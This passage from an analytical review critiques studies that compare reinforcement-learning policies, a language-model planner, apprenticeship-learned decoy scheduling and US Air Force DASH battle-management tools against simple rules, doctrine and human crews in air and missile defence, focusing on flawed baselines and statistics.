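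The learned policy also had the advantage of training for 80 million decisions in the simulator that Palmas used for the test. The attacks in the test were new, but the three zones, the four guns, the number of drones, the range of drone speeds and the chance of a kill at each aiming error were the same as in training. The drones followed preset paths and did not react to the guns. Palmas writes that the policy can adapt to different densities and layouts without retraining, but did not vary either in the experiment.

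The policy's inputs also leave out the positions and values of the zones, so it can only have learned them indirectly, from the penalties during training. If a commander decided during an attack that the zone worth 2 had become the most important, the policy would have no input for the new value, whereas the hand-written rule could be updated by changing one number.

Palmas intends the policy as a decision aid that ranks targets for a human operator. He leaves decoys, gaps in detection and field trials to future work. The experiment shows that PPO can learn a useful policy under difficult conditions, including noisy sensors and slow guns, but the 22 per cent margin is over only one rule in one layout.

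### Simple rules that are harder to beat

Learned policies gain much less when the rule they are compared with is well designed. *Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cooperative Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment in a Multiagent Engagement* (Merkulov, Iceland and colleagues, 2025) studies a defence with two waves of interceptors. The first wave attacks targets chosen in advance, and the second follows to attack the survivors. Because the second wave has to set off before anyone knows which targets will survive, each of its interceptors first heads for a "virtual target", a point from which it can still turn towards several real ones.

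In an invented example of this trade-off, two missiles are approaching and the first wave has a 70 per cent chance of stopping each. A second-wave interceptor that flies straight at one missile has an 80 per cent chance of destroying it if it survives the first wave, but cannot turn to the other. It therefore destroys 0.24 missiles on average (0.3 × 0.8). An interceptor that flies between the two can turn to either, and there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one survives. If turning later reduces its chance of a hit to 60 per cent, it still destroys 0.31 missiles on average (0.51 × 0.6). Flying between the missiles is worse than flying straight at one only if that chance falls below about 47 per cent.

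The team trained a policy to choose the virtual targets, with a reward based on the predicted chances of interception. They also wrote a greedy rule, in which each interceptor in turn picks the virtual target that adds most to those chances. They report that the learned policy "wins slightly over Greedy" and that the greedy rule approximates it well. *Reinforcement Learning Based Decentralized Weapon-Target Assignment and Guidance* (Merkulov, Iceland and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, had already combined reinforcement learning with a greedy search, and its allocation had to respect the limits on how each interceptor can fly.

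A small gain over a good greedy rule is consistent with the mathematical results. The greedy policies that Chen and colleagues tested came within about 1 per cent of the optimum in small engagements, so a learned policy could do almost no better there. Larger gains have to come from features outside that model, such as guns that take time to turn or threats that differ in value. A study that reports a large gain should therefore show which feature produced it, and that a greedy rule that accounts for the same feature performs worse.

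Small problems allow a stricter test, because a computer can find the best policy and measure how far the approximate one falls short. Davis made this comparison at the US Air Force Institute of Technology in *Determination of Fire Control Policies via Approximate Dynamic Programming*. Approximate dynamic programming estimates future loss instead of calculating it exactly for every state. In the baseline scenario, the approximate policy was on average 7.74 per cent short of the optimum. It took a few minutes to compute, compared with 12 hours for the exact solution. In the earlier example with missiles A and B, a gap of that size would raise the expected loss from 1.134 to about 1.22. Errors may be larger in some states, since Davis found high-quality decisions for a majority of states but not all.

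### A language model as the planner

In *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making*, Autenrieb and Ostermann (2025) of the German Aerospace Center replace the assignment algorithm with a large language model. Their program sends the model a text prompt with the distance and closing speed for every interceptor-target pair, the time until each target arrives, the threat levels, the priorities of the defended assets and the previous assignment. The model returns a row of numbers assigning each interceptor a target. The program checks the format, queries the model again if the answer is malformed, and switches to a conventional solver if the errors continue. Each query takes one to two seconds.

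Autenrieb and Ostermann ran their test in a single two-dimensional scenario with ten interceptors, ten non-manoeuvring targets and three assets. The interceptors stopped all ten targets. Autenrieb and Ostermann report that conventional algorithms achieved "similar or comparable" performance, but they give no figures and leave thorough benchmarking to future work. If every method stops all ten targets, the scenario is too easy to show which is better.

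It is also unclear how much the language model contributed to the success. The program calculates the first assignment with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the optimal one-to-one matching, or picks one at random. The model then receives a prompt with an instruction to keep the previous assignment unless a change is clearly advantageous. When the first assignment came from the Hungarian algorithm, a model that copied the previous assignment every time would probably have done well here. The Hungarian algorithm also takes far less than a millisecond to match ten interceptors to ten targets.

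Autenrieb and Ostermann see two advantages in the language model: nobody has to set weights for distance, speed and priority, and the model can explain its choices. But the model still has to trade off these three factors, and a commander can't inspect how it does so, whereas they could read the weights in a formula. Relying on the explanations is also risky, because they can be wrong. In the paper's illustrative response, the explanation describes new targets for interceptors 4 and 8, but the row of numbers is identical to the previous assignment.

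The experiment used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It shows that a program can include a language model in its decision loop and get valid assignments back. Newer models are much more capable, so the result doesn't set a limit on what language models can do in this role.

### Firing doctrine in place of a crew

Some studies compare an algorithm with firing doctrine, which is closer to what a crew does than a rule invented for the experiment. *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Approach for Comparing Firing Solutions* (Summers, 2017), a master's thesis by a US officer, reports that the U.S. Army uses a "shoot-shoot-look" policy, firing two interceptors at each missile before checking the result. The published version, *An approximate dynamic programming approach for comparing firing policies* (Summers, Robbins and Lunday, 2020), tests policies from approximate dynamic programming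 against two fixed rules. One fires two interceptors at every ballistic missile, and the other fires one.

Firing two interceptors at each missile was not the best policy in any of the cases tested. The computed policies beat both this rule and the rule of firing one interceptor at each missile when the conflict was short and the attacker's missiles were sophisticated. When the conflict was long and the missiles were less sophisticated, the one-interceptor rule beat the computed policies.

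The length of the conflict matters because both rules ignore how many interceptors are left. Suppose that a battery has 24 interceptors, each with a 0.7 probability of kill, and that missiles arrive one at a time. Against 12 missiles, firing two interceptors at each lets through 1.08 on average, and firing one at each lets through 3.6. Against 24 missiles, firing two at each empties the magazine halfway through and lets through 13.08 on average, compared with 7.2 for firing one at each. Firing one at each is the better rule if 16 or more missiles arrive.

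An optimal policy could never do worse on average than firing one interceptor per missile in the same model, because it could always do the same. The computed policies therefore did worse than that rule in long conflicts because of errors in the approximation. This is a useful warning for any learned policy, since a designer who had compared the computed policies only with the Army's rule would not have noticed the problem.

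Doctrine is an imperfect substitute for a crew. It is written down, real units train with it, and any researcher can reproduce it. But the rule in this study fires two interceptors "regardless of inventory status", and a competent officer with four interceptors left and ten missiles on the way would probably not. The U.S. Army's manual also allows for single shots. A tired crew under attack, however, may follow the doctrine late or apply it to the wrong track, and so do worse than the simulated rule. Beating the doctrine therefore shows that it can be improved, but not whether the algorithm would beat a real crew, which could do better or worse than the rule.

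*Alpha C2* (Fu, Fan and colleagues, 2020) is subtitled "An Intelligent Air Defense Commander Independent of Human Decision-Making". It describes the ultimate goal of the field as a command system with the skill of excellent human commanders and more agility and stability than people have. Neither the subtitle nor this goal establishes that any person played against Alpha C2, so they aren't evidence about human performance.

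None of these comparisons includes a human expert as a baseline. An expert might save interceptors for a second raid, but a simulator that models only one raid can't score the benefit of doing so. The policies described here learned only from simulated results, although a policy can also learn from recordings of human play.

### Results that the inputs decide in advance

Two recent papers report numerical results that strongly favour AI in air defence, but their designs made such results almost certain. *Enhancing Ballistic Missile Defence* (Rahman, 2025), an article in an Indian defence journal, concludes that AI-integrated defences significantly outperform traditional ones. Its main evidence on large attacks is a simulation of 100 missiles fired at each type of defence. For each missile, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1. The AI-integrated defence succeeds if the number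 is below 0.8, and the traditional one if it is below 0.5. The AI-integrated defence intercepted 70 missiles and the traditional one intercepted 55.

Rahman assumed the values 0.8 and 0.5, so the advantage of AI is an input to the simulation, and no algorithm assigns weapons in it. The random draws understate the assumed advantage, since a defence with an 80 per cent success rate would stop 70 or fewer out of 100 only about 1 per cent of the time.

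In a separate comparison, Rahman assumes success rates of 0.85 and 0.60, then uses a t-test to check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. The resulting probability has 75 zeros after the decimal point, but the two rates differ by assumption, and a t-test will always detect such a difference with enough simulated missiles. Rahman also assumes that the AI-integrated system raises more false alarms, with a rate of 0.5 against 0.15 in the text and 0.2 against 0.10 in a table, but then reports that it raises far fewer.

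Taşdemir and Atan (2026), in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a network that takes 26 facts about an aircraft or missile, such as distance, speed and altitude, and produces a threat score. On the test data, the correlation between the network's scores and the target scores was 0.9617, where 1 would be a perfect match. This correlation is evidence of good threat assessment only if the target scores measure danger.

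The data covered 223 targets from the results tables of 56 published studies. Recording 26 facts for each target required 5,798 entries, but the studies supplied only 1,552. Taşdemir and Atan estimated the other 4,246, or 73 per cent, from similar targets. Because they drew on targets with similar threat scores, the network's inputs already contained some of the information it was supposed to predict.

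The target score has a similar problem. It is the square root of the published threat score multiplied by a second score, which is a weighted sum of the same 26 facts that the network receives. A high correlation is therefore to be expected, because the target score is calculated partly from the network's own inputs. The test set is also small, with about 45 targets. The best figure came from trying several versions of the network, and the others had correlations between 0.89 and 0.95 on the test data.

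The weights in the sum reflect how often the 56 studies used each fact. Distance appears in 49 studies and has a weight of 0.133. Whether the target has launched a missile appears in three and has a weight of 0.008. How often studies use a fact is a poor guide to its importance in combat, because researchers may leave it out if it is hard to obtain or matters only late in an engagement.

Taşdemir and Atan asked 38 experts to rank 20 types of target by priority. The experts disagreed widely, and Taşdemir and Atan used the average and median of their rankings, which may not match any single expert's judgement. The experts did not compete with the network or assess its output. No weapons are fired in the study, so there are no leakers or damage to count, and Taşdemir and Atan leave the link to automatic weapon assignment for future work.

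## The anti-ship missile defence experiment with human players

In *Human-Machine Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling*, Gombolay, Jensen and colleagues (2018) used recordings of human play to train a policy that defends a ship with decoys, then compared its scores with the players'. Most of the team worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) or its Lincoln Laboratory, a federally funded research centre.

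The policy scored higher than the average player in 12 of 16 scenarios. Unlike the simulation studies, this experiment compared the policy with human players. However, an average player is a lower standard than an expert, and the published statistics overstate how certain the result is.

### A training game about decoys

The players used only soft-kill defences. An anti-ship missile selects its own target as it approaches, and a decoy works if the missile selects it instead of the ship. How a missile selects its target depends on its design. A heat-seeking missile may follow a decoy that gives off a lot of heat. Other missiles select the nearest or farthest object, or compare how strongly each object reflects or emits radar. The defender therefore has to choose the right type of decoy, put it in the right place and launch it at the right time.

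Decoys also interfere with each other. If a missile is already following one decoy, a second may draw it onto a path that ends at the ship. Decoys also last for different lengths of time. A flare soon burns out, while a hovering drone can last for the whole engagement, so one missile may need several decoys in turn, and one decoy may divert several missiles. The one-at-a-time rule is therefore not guaranteed to give the best plan for decoys, although it is for identical interceptors.

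The game, Strike Group Defender, trains sailors to make these choices. Lincoln Laboratory developed it with the game company Pipeworks under the direction of the Office of Naval Research. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's short project note, *Strike Group Defender*, a crew has only seconds to decide which combination of defences will keep the ship from being hit.

The version in the experiment had five types of decoy and ten types of threat. Gombolay and colleagues' 2017 conference paper, which has the same title as the 2018 one, describes the level in more detail. Ten missiles approach from several directions, at fixed bearings and launch times. The player has a limited stock of decoys and doesn't know in advance how each missile will choose its target. Points depend on the following events:

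| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The player neutralises a missile | +10,000 |
| A missile hits the ship | −5,000 |
| A missile spends one second homing in on a decoy | +2 |
| A missile spends one second homing in on the ship | −1 |
| The player launches a decoy | −25 to −1,000, depending on type |

Diverting a missile scores 15,000 points more than being hit by it, which equals the cost of 15 of the most expensive decoys. The score therefore depends mainly on how many missiles get through, with small adjustments for cost and time.

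The team collected 311 games by 35 people, covering 45 threat configurations. According to the group's earlier paper, *Apprenticeship Scheduling* (2016), the players were staff and contractors at Lincoln Laboratory. Their expertise ranged from being "generally knowledgeable" about the problem to having professional experience or training in anti-ship missile defence. The main analysis uses only the 16 configurations in which at least one player diverted every missile. These account for 162 games by 27 people, or about ten games per configuration and six per person.

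### Learning from the choices that players make

Experts can usually list the factors they consider, but find it harder to explain how they combine them. The team's method, apprenticeship scheduling, infers this from what the experts do. When a player launches a decoy, the recording shows the chosen action, and the program can work out what else the player could have done at that moment. The recording doesn't show how the player would have ranked the rejected actions, so the program compares each of them only with the chosen one.

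Each option i has a list of features, γ_i, that describes it. The situation as a whole has another list, ξ, such as how many decoys of each type remain. If the player chose option i and rejected option x, the program creates two training examples:

[ξ, γ_i − γ_x] with the label 1 (better)

[ξ, γ_x − γ_i] with the label 0 (worse)

The features in ξ stay outside the subtraction because they are the same for every option and would cancel out.

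In a simplified example, a player has three options and chooses the drone:

| Option | Missiles it would divert | Missiles it would lure into the ship |
|---|---|---|
| Drone behind the ship | 2 | 0 |
| Flare to the left | 1 | 0 |
| Chaff to the right | 2 | 1 |

Subtracting the flare's features from the drone's gives (1, 0), and subtracting the chaff's gives (0, −1). Both get the label "better". The reverse subtractions give (−1, 0) and (0, 1), and both get the label "worse". This choice produces four training examples, and a choice among 20 options would produce 38.

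The program then fits a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that leads to a label. A tree that fits these four examples would label the option that lures fewer missiles into the ship as better. If both options lure the same number, it would label the one that diverts more missiles as better.

In a new situation, the program compares every option with every other, adds up the results for each, and picks the option with the highest total. A second decision tree then determines whether the program carries out that option or waits. In the experiment, an option was to use a particular decoy at a particular place against a particular missile. The features recorded whether a decoy would distract a given missile, lure it into the ship or leave it unaffected, rather than recording counts.

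Because the tree compares only two options at a time, it works with any number of missiles and decoys. Palmas's network, by contrast, could not handle more than 50 drones. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge, however, that pairwise comparisons can contradict each other. The tree might rank A above B, B above C and C above A. The program can also choose B even though the tree ranks A above B, because B has the higher total over all the comparisons.

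The team first checked whether the method could recover a known set of rules. They wrote a program to act as the expert. It assigned 20 tasks to two workers and switched between three rules depending on what was causing delays. The best version of the learned policy scheduled the correct task at the correct time in 95 per cent of cases, and correctly waited in 96 per cent. In another test, the program made a random mistake 20 per cent of the time. After the team tuned the decision tree, 15 of these flawed schedules were enough for the policy to average at least 90 per cent on both measures.

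Agreement is a fair measure in that test because the correct answer is known. The team compared scores for the ship game, where the correct answer is not known.

### The result in 16 scenarios

The team took one successful game from each of the 16 configurations. They trained the policy on 15 of these games, had it play the remaining configuration, and repeated this until it had played all 16. They therefore never trained the policy on a recorded solution to the configuration it was about to play.

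The policy's mean score was 87,540, compared with 74,728 for the players. If every game had ten missiles, as in the 2017 description, these scores can be roughly converted into hits. Ignoring the points for decoys and time, the players' mean corresponds to about 1.7 hits per game and the policy's to about 0.8, nearly one fewer.

Gombolay and colleagues tested the result by counting scenarios. The policy beat the players' mean score in 12 scenarios and fell below it in four. If the policy and the players were equally good, each scenario would be like a coin toss, so the test calculates the probability of getting at least 12 heads in 16 tosses. This probability is reported as 0.011 in the 2016 paper and as less than 0.011 in the 2018 paper.

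Both figures are too low. There are 65,536 equally likely sequences of 16 tosses, and by this report's own calculation, the probabilities are:

12 or more heads: (1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 = 0.038

13 or more heads: (560 + 120 + 16 + 1) / 65,536 = 0.011

A footnote in *Apprenticeship Scheduling* shows how the error arose. Its formula subtracts the probability of 0 to 12 heads from 1. This leaves the probability of 13 or more heads and excludes exactly 12, the result the team observed.

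The corrected figure of 0.038 is still below the team's significance threshold of 0.05, but much closer to it. If the players had won one more scenario, the probability would have been 0.105. A two-sided test, which also allows for the possibility that the policy is worse than the players, gives 0.077 for the actual result. The policy won 75 per cent of the scenarios, with a 95 per cent confidence interval for its true win rate of about 48 to 93 per cent.

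The team also says "with 95% certainty" that the policy outperformed the average player in most scenarios. The test does not support this wording, because it measures how often such a result would occur if there were no difference, not the probability that a difference exists.

The 16 scenarios were also not fully separate trials. Any two of the 16 training sets shared 14 of their 15 games, and many of the players contributed scores to several scenarios. A strategy that happened to suit this level could have helped the policy in all of them. The coin-toss calculation does not account for these links, so even 0.038 probably overstates the strength of the evidence.

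### Beating the average player

The policy learned only from games in which a player had diverted every missile, but the players' mean came from all 162 games, including the failures. A person who could reliably repeat what the most successful players did would also beat that mean. The experiment therefore shows that the method can learn something useful from good games and apply it to a new attack, but not that the policy improved on what the best players did.

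The policy also could not divert more missiles than the best player, because in each of the 16 chosen configurations at least one person had diverted them all. At best, it could match that person or score a few points more on decoys and time.

The policy almost certainly did worse than at least one player in at least one scenario. A perfect defence against ten missiles scores around 100,000. The policy's scores had a mean of 87,540 and a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores vary, of 16,842. With a maximum near 100,000, scores can vary this much only if at least one is about 70,000 or lower, which is roughly the score for two hits. In that same scenario, at least one player had diverted every missile.

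The players' scores varied even more, with a standard deviation of 26,824. By the same reasoning, at least one of their results was about 50,000 or lower. A few very bad results can pull a mean well below what most people achieve. For example, if five players score 98,000, 97,000, 96,000, 95,000 and 20,000, their mean is 81,200, so a policy that scores 90,000 beats the mean but loses to four of the five. The published figures don't show how often this happened, but a count of the individual games the policy beat would.

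The word "expert" is also too strong for some of the players, who were only generally knowledgeable about the problem. The 2018 paper concludes that the policy performed better than the "average human expert", and Gombolay and colleagues described the players in 2017 as "military domain experts". The team reports one mean for all the players, so the policy can't be compared with only those who had professional training. None of the papers reports a test against the tactical action officers and electronic warfare teams who make these decisions at sea.

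The players had about six games each in the 16 configurations. If the mean includes their first attempts, some of the policy's advantage may also come from their inexperience with the game.

The comparison leaves out the other 29 configurations, in which nobody diverted every missile. They may have been harder, but people also played them less. They were played 149 times in total, or about five times each, half as often per configuration as the 16 that the team kept. Some may not have had enough attempts for anyone to succeed. If they were harder, help from a machine would be most valuable there, but the team gives no scores for the policy on them.

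The policy's inputs may also have given it an advantage. Its features recorded whether a decoy would distract a missile or lure it into the ship, which a player had to work out under time pressure without knowing in advance how the missile would behave. If the program calculated these features from the game's own rules, the policy started with much of the problem already solved. Gombolay and colleagues do not explain how the program obtained the features or whether the players could see the same information. The policy's lead might shrink if it had to infer each missile's behaviour from its movements, as a crew would.

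### What the game score leaves out

The players and the policy had only decoys. A real ship can also shoot missiles down, and an interceptor that destroys a missile early may make a decoy unnecessary. The published scoring also does not penalise mistaken identification, such as treating a civilian aircraft as a missile.

The score also counts every hit equally. Suppose that over ten games with ten missiles each, one defender takes one hit per game and another takes all ten hits in a single game. Apart from the score's terms for decoys and time, their totals are the same, but the first has ten damaged ships and the second has one that has probably sunk. Which record is better depends on how many hits a ship can survive. The static formula has the same problem when several missiles are heading for one target. The team reports mean scores, but not how often the policy or the players kept the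 ship free of hits.

*Evaluation of Strike Group Defender as a training platform* (McDowell, 2016) reports that a group at the Naval Postgraduate School assessed the game positively as a training tool. The assessment was not fully independent, because the Office of Naval Research requested it and lists the school among those that helped with the project. More importantly, a game can teach sailors useful principles even if its scores poorly predict how well they, or an algorithm, would defend a real ship.

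The policy played alone in the missile experiment and didn't advise an operator, so the scores don't measure whether a crew would do better with such a decision aid. Gombolay and colleagues tested advice in the same paper, but with nurses in a hospital simulation. They conclude from the missile result that the policy could form the basis of a tool for training people who score below the best players.

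### Using the learned plan to speed up an exact solver

A learned policy is not guaranteed to produce a plan close to the best one, so Gombolay and colleagues combined it with an exact solver in a system called Collaborative Optimization via Apprenticeship Scheduling (COVAS). The policy quickly produces a plan, and the solver improves it until it can prove that no significantly better plan exists.

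The solver works on a mathematical version of the game. Its aim is to:

minimise α Σ_d c_d U_d − α′ Σ_d,m,t A_dmt − α″ Σ_m V_m

The indices d, m and t stand for decoys, missiles and seconds, and c_d is the cost of decoy d. U_d is 1 if the plan uses decoy d, A_dmt is 1 if missile m is following decoy d at time t, and V_m is 1 if the plan diverts missile m. All three variables are 0 otherwise.

The weights α, α′ and α″ set the importance of saving decoys, keeping missiles on decoys and diverting missiles. The team doesn't give the weights' values, but 1, 3 and 15,000 would reproduce the game's scoring if every missile that is not diverted hits the ship. The second weight would be 3 because each second that a missile follows a decoy instead of the ship earns 2 points and avoids losing 1. The third would be 15,000 because each diverted missile earns 10,000 points and avoids losing 5,000.

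A plan must also obey constraints that describe how missiles and decoys behave:

- Each decoy can go to only one place and lasts for a fixed time.
- A missile in range always follows either the ship or a decoy. Once it locks on to the ship, no decoy can distract it until it next reassesses its target.
- A plan diverts a missile only if the missile is following a decoy in its final seconds.
- A new decoy must not make a missile swing across the ship when it is too close to turn away.

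Even a small engagement leads to a large problem. With five decoys, ten missiles and 120 one-second steps, there are 6,000 binary variables of the form A_dmt alone.

The solver uses branch and bound, a standard method that divides the possible plans into groups and calculates an upper limit on the score of the plans in each group. If the learned policy supplies a plan worth 90,000 points, the solver can discard every group whose limit is below 90,000. Without that plan, it has to find a good one before it can discard as much. The operator can also stop the search early and see how far the current plan could be from the best.

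Before accepting an action from the learned policy, COVAS tests whether the decoy would draw a missile into the ship. If so, it tests the policy's next choice. If every choice fails, it takes no action at that moment.

In 2017, Gombolay and colleagues trained the COVAS policy on the best game from each of 40 configurations, then compared COVAS with Gurobi, a commercial solver, running without a learned plan. COVAS found the optimal plan 6.7 times faster than Gurobi on average, and was 3.1 times faster at finding a plan better than the human player's.

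They then trained the policy on the ten-missile level and generated new attacks of 10, 15 and 20 missiles, on which COVAS was respectively 4.6, 7.9 and 9.5 times faster than Gurobi alone. These results are the source of the claims that it is up to 9.5 times faster and can solve problems twice as large as those in the human demonstrations. The larger attacks used the same set of bearings as the training level, so they were not entirely new.

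These speed ratios compare one computer method with another. The team reports no human scores for attacks of 15 or 20 missiles. Readers also can't tell from a ratio whether the answer would arrive in time. If the solver alone took ten minutes, a method 9.5 times faster would still take 63 seconds, which is too long for a crew that has to act within seconds.

COVAS's solver requires advance knowledge of when every missile will arrive and which decoys will attract it, whereas the players had to respond as the attack unfolded. The comparison with human plans is therefore less favourable to COVAS than it sounds, because a program with complete knowledge of the attack would be expected to improve on them. Its plans could still be useful afterwards, for example to show trainees what the best defence would have been. Gombolay and colleagues left uncertainty about missile behaviour and timing to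 future work.

The abstract of the 2018 paper's preprint describes the solutions as "substantially superior to those produced by human domain experts". The corresponding sentence in the journal version claims only that COVAS finds optimal solutions up to 9.5 times faster than a leading optimisation algorithm, which is closer to what the experiment measured.

The speed advantage also depends on the quality of the learned starting plan. To measure this, the team ran 2,025 tests on artificial scheduling problems, adding errors to the starting plans. When travel distance was the main difficulty, COVAS kept its advantage over the solver alone as long as the starting plan's objective value was no more than 1.34 to 1.88 times the optimum, depending on the type of error. When deadlines were the main difficulty, the limit was only 1.12 to 1.14 times the optimum. Decoy placement also depends heavily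 on timing, so a starting plan only moderately worse than the best might save little or no time. The team didn't repeat this analysis on the missile problem, so the limits may differ there.

### Later studies

A limited search found no later experiment that compares a learned policy with trained people in missile defence. The nearest is *Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which simulates the defence of an airport against drones. It uses non-expert participants and mainly examines how people can best help a policy learn. Correcting the policy's actions as it ran improved learning more than giving it demonstrations to copy, and participants found making corrections less demanding than fully controlling the drones themselves.

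Other research has continued to compare policies with algorithms. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Weapons to Targets Assignment in a Hypersonic strike* (Gaudet, Drozd and Furfaro, 2023) describes a policy trained for the attacking side, which aims to destroy the most valuable targets while some of its weapons are intercepted. It reports near-optimal results about 1,000 times faster than an integer-programming method. That is a far larger gain in speed than COVAS achieved, but the comparison was with integer programming, not human planners.

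## US Air Force trials of AI tools against military crews

Since 2025 the US Air Force has run two-week experiments, called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), in which military crews tackle simulated battle problems with and without AI tools. The sprints concern general battle management, which means directing aircraft, weapons, sensors and supporting units across a whole fight, rather than missile defence, but the second sprint did test the choice of a weapon for a target. Officials reported that one tool made far fewer errors than the crews in the third sprint.

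The Air Force's Advanced Battle Management System team leads the sprints and holds them at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the team divides command and control into 52 decisions, and each sprint focuses on one. Companies write or adapt software during each sprint. Air battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft from radar screens, try it and tell the programmers what to fix.

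The first sprint, in April 2025, focused on identifying the actions a crew could take against a given unit or object. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes how American and Canadian personnel ran one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The Air Force reported that decisions came seven times faster with AI, with three times as many valid solutions and a machine error rate on par with the human one. However, the crew ran the AI scenario second, so practice could explain part of the gain. If half the crews had started with the AI tools, the Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the AI. Officials have not said whether any crew started with the AI tools in the later sprints.

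### Choosing a weapon for each target

DASH 2 took place in July 2025. The task was to find the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target, which the Air Force calls "match effectors". Six companies and one team of military programmers each built a tool. When a tasking order arrived, the tool produced a ranked list of weapons, often with reasons, and the battle manager chose from it. DefenseScoop reports that the scenario mostly involved attacking the enemy, but the available systems included Navy destroyers and the Army's THAAD batteries, which intercept ballistic missiles.

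This is close to weapon-target assignment, but a list that ranks weapons for one target at a time can put the same scarce weapon at the top for two targets. The long-range interceptor in the earlier example would top the list for both missiles, although the best plan saves it for B. Officials say the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation. These criteria could cover such conflicts, but officials have not explained how the tools applied them.

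*Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025) reports that the tools made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than crews working alone. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The department describes the software's accuracy as on par with human performance but does not give the crews' error rate, so it is unclear how accurate the tools were.

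The final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the tools, but the published figures mostly describe the software's output and don't show how good the crews' final choices were when they used it.

The speed figures also vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force member of the same team, said that people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the tools took about eight seconds to produce ten. By his account, the machines delivered a set of plans 120 times faster, or 400 times faster per plan. One battle manager said the process took about ten minutes without the tools. Ohlund's lower figure may include the time people needed to read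 the recommendations and choose one, but he did not say so.

### Fast recommendations that would not have worked

Claude also said that the machine's plans in DASH 2 "weren't necessarily completely viable". In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example that a tool might select a weapon with an infrared sensor without taking account of cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. An operator who knows the weapon but hasn't checked the weather could easily approve this plan. Claude blamed the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and expected later versions to handle such details. He expected that, for the foreseeable future, a person would still need to check the plans.

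Some errors of this kind are easy to correct once found. According to the Department of War, a single change to the algorithm in one company's tool would have raised the share of valid recommendations from about 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. This also means that one mistake in the code affected at least a fifth of the tool's recommendations, whereas a crew's mistakes are more likely to differ from one person to the next.

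The number of options makes checking harder. A tool that produces 6,000 solutions to 20 problems offers about 300 for each. If 70 per cent are valid, 90 of the 300 are not, and a person who spent ten seconds on each option would need 50 minutes to check them all. In practice, a battle manager would probably look only at the top few, so the error rate among those matters most, but the Air Force has not published it. People may also miss errors in the options they do check, which the experiments in the next section examine.

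### The 97 per cent result in DASH 3

DASH 3 followed in September 2025, with personnel from the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The task was to produce courses of action, which are proposed plans for which forces do what, and when. A plan might combine a bomber with the refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance it needs. Other problems included protecting a disabled Navy vessel and moving aircraft from a damaged base.

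The official account is Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an article from an Air Force wing's public affairs office. It reports that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", compared with 48 per cent of the crews'. The crews typically took about 19 minutes, while Ohlund said the tools could generate plans in under one minute. He also described the machine recommendations as up to 90 per cent faster, which would mean just under two minutes if he was comparing them with the crews' 19 minutes.

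Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in a later interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately set problems outside the crews' normal training. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, satellites, cyber operations and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews had an hour to solve the problems, and the organisers kept them under pressure to create realistic stress.

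The data were unfamiliar too. Real performance figures for weapons are classified, and clearing new software to use them can take months, so the organisers substituted unclassified approximations. An operator who knew the range of a real missile would have had to ignore it and use the figure in the briefing package. The package was about 20 pages long and included everything from the commander's intent to spreadsheets of each weapon's chance of defeating a given target. Under pressure, people forgot or misremembered some of it, but the best tools retained all of it.

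The software was also new to these problems, and both sides received the same package. However, Ohlund said that developers at the company behind the 97 per cent result had "normalized all the data", adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form that their program could use. The score therefore reflects their work as well as the tool's ability to plan. The crews might have made fewer mistakes with a searchable table instead of 20 pages to remember. In a real operation, somebody would have to repeat the preparation whenever the data changed, and the published accounts give no figure for how long it took.

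The crews' 48 per cent may be a fair estimate of how well such personnel would handle an unfamiliar problem involving several services. DefenseScoop quotes a battle manager at DASH 2 who said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems. The figure is a much poorer estimate of how a Patriot crew or a ship's tactical action officer would perform. They use their own weapons, know those weapons' limits and practise the same kind of engagement many times, so the gap between crew and machine would probably be smaller.

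### Why the best of six tools looks better than it is

The 97 per cent figure is the best tool's score, and the Air Force has not published the others. The highest of several scores usually overstates how good the tool is, because it tends to be partly due to luck.

An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Six equally good tools each have an 85 per cent chance of producing a viable plan, and judges assess 20 plans from each. A tool gets 17 right on average, but by chance some get 15 or 16 and others 18 or 19. The chance that a given tool gets 18 or fewer right is 0.824, so the chance that all six do is 0.824⁶, or 0.31. This leaves a 69 per cent chance that at least one gets 19 or 20. Repeating the calculation for every possible score gives an average best score of 18.85 out of 20, or about 94 per cent. Someone who saw only the winner's score would overestimate that tool's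 ability by about nine percentage points on average.

The effect is smaller when the judges assess more plans. With 200 plans from each tool, the average best score in the illustration would be about 88 per cent. The number of plans behind the DASH 3 result is not public, but a score that rounds to 97 per cent requires at least 29. There were seven tools, including the military team's. With seven equally good tools and 20 plans from each, the average best score would rise to about 95 per cent.

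Luck of this kind can explain at most part of the difference between 97 and 48 per cent. If six tools each had the crews' 48 per cent chance of success on each plan, the best would score about 62 per cent on average over 20 plans. The winning tool therefore probably produced viable plans more often than the crews on these problems, but its true rate may be below 97 per cent. The Air Force could settle the question of its true rate by testing the winner again on new problems, or by publishing all seven scores.

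Comparing the best tool with typical crews is also uneven, much like the decoy-game experiment's comparison of its policy with average players. A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew.

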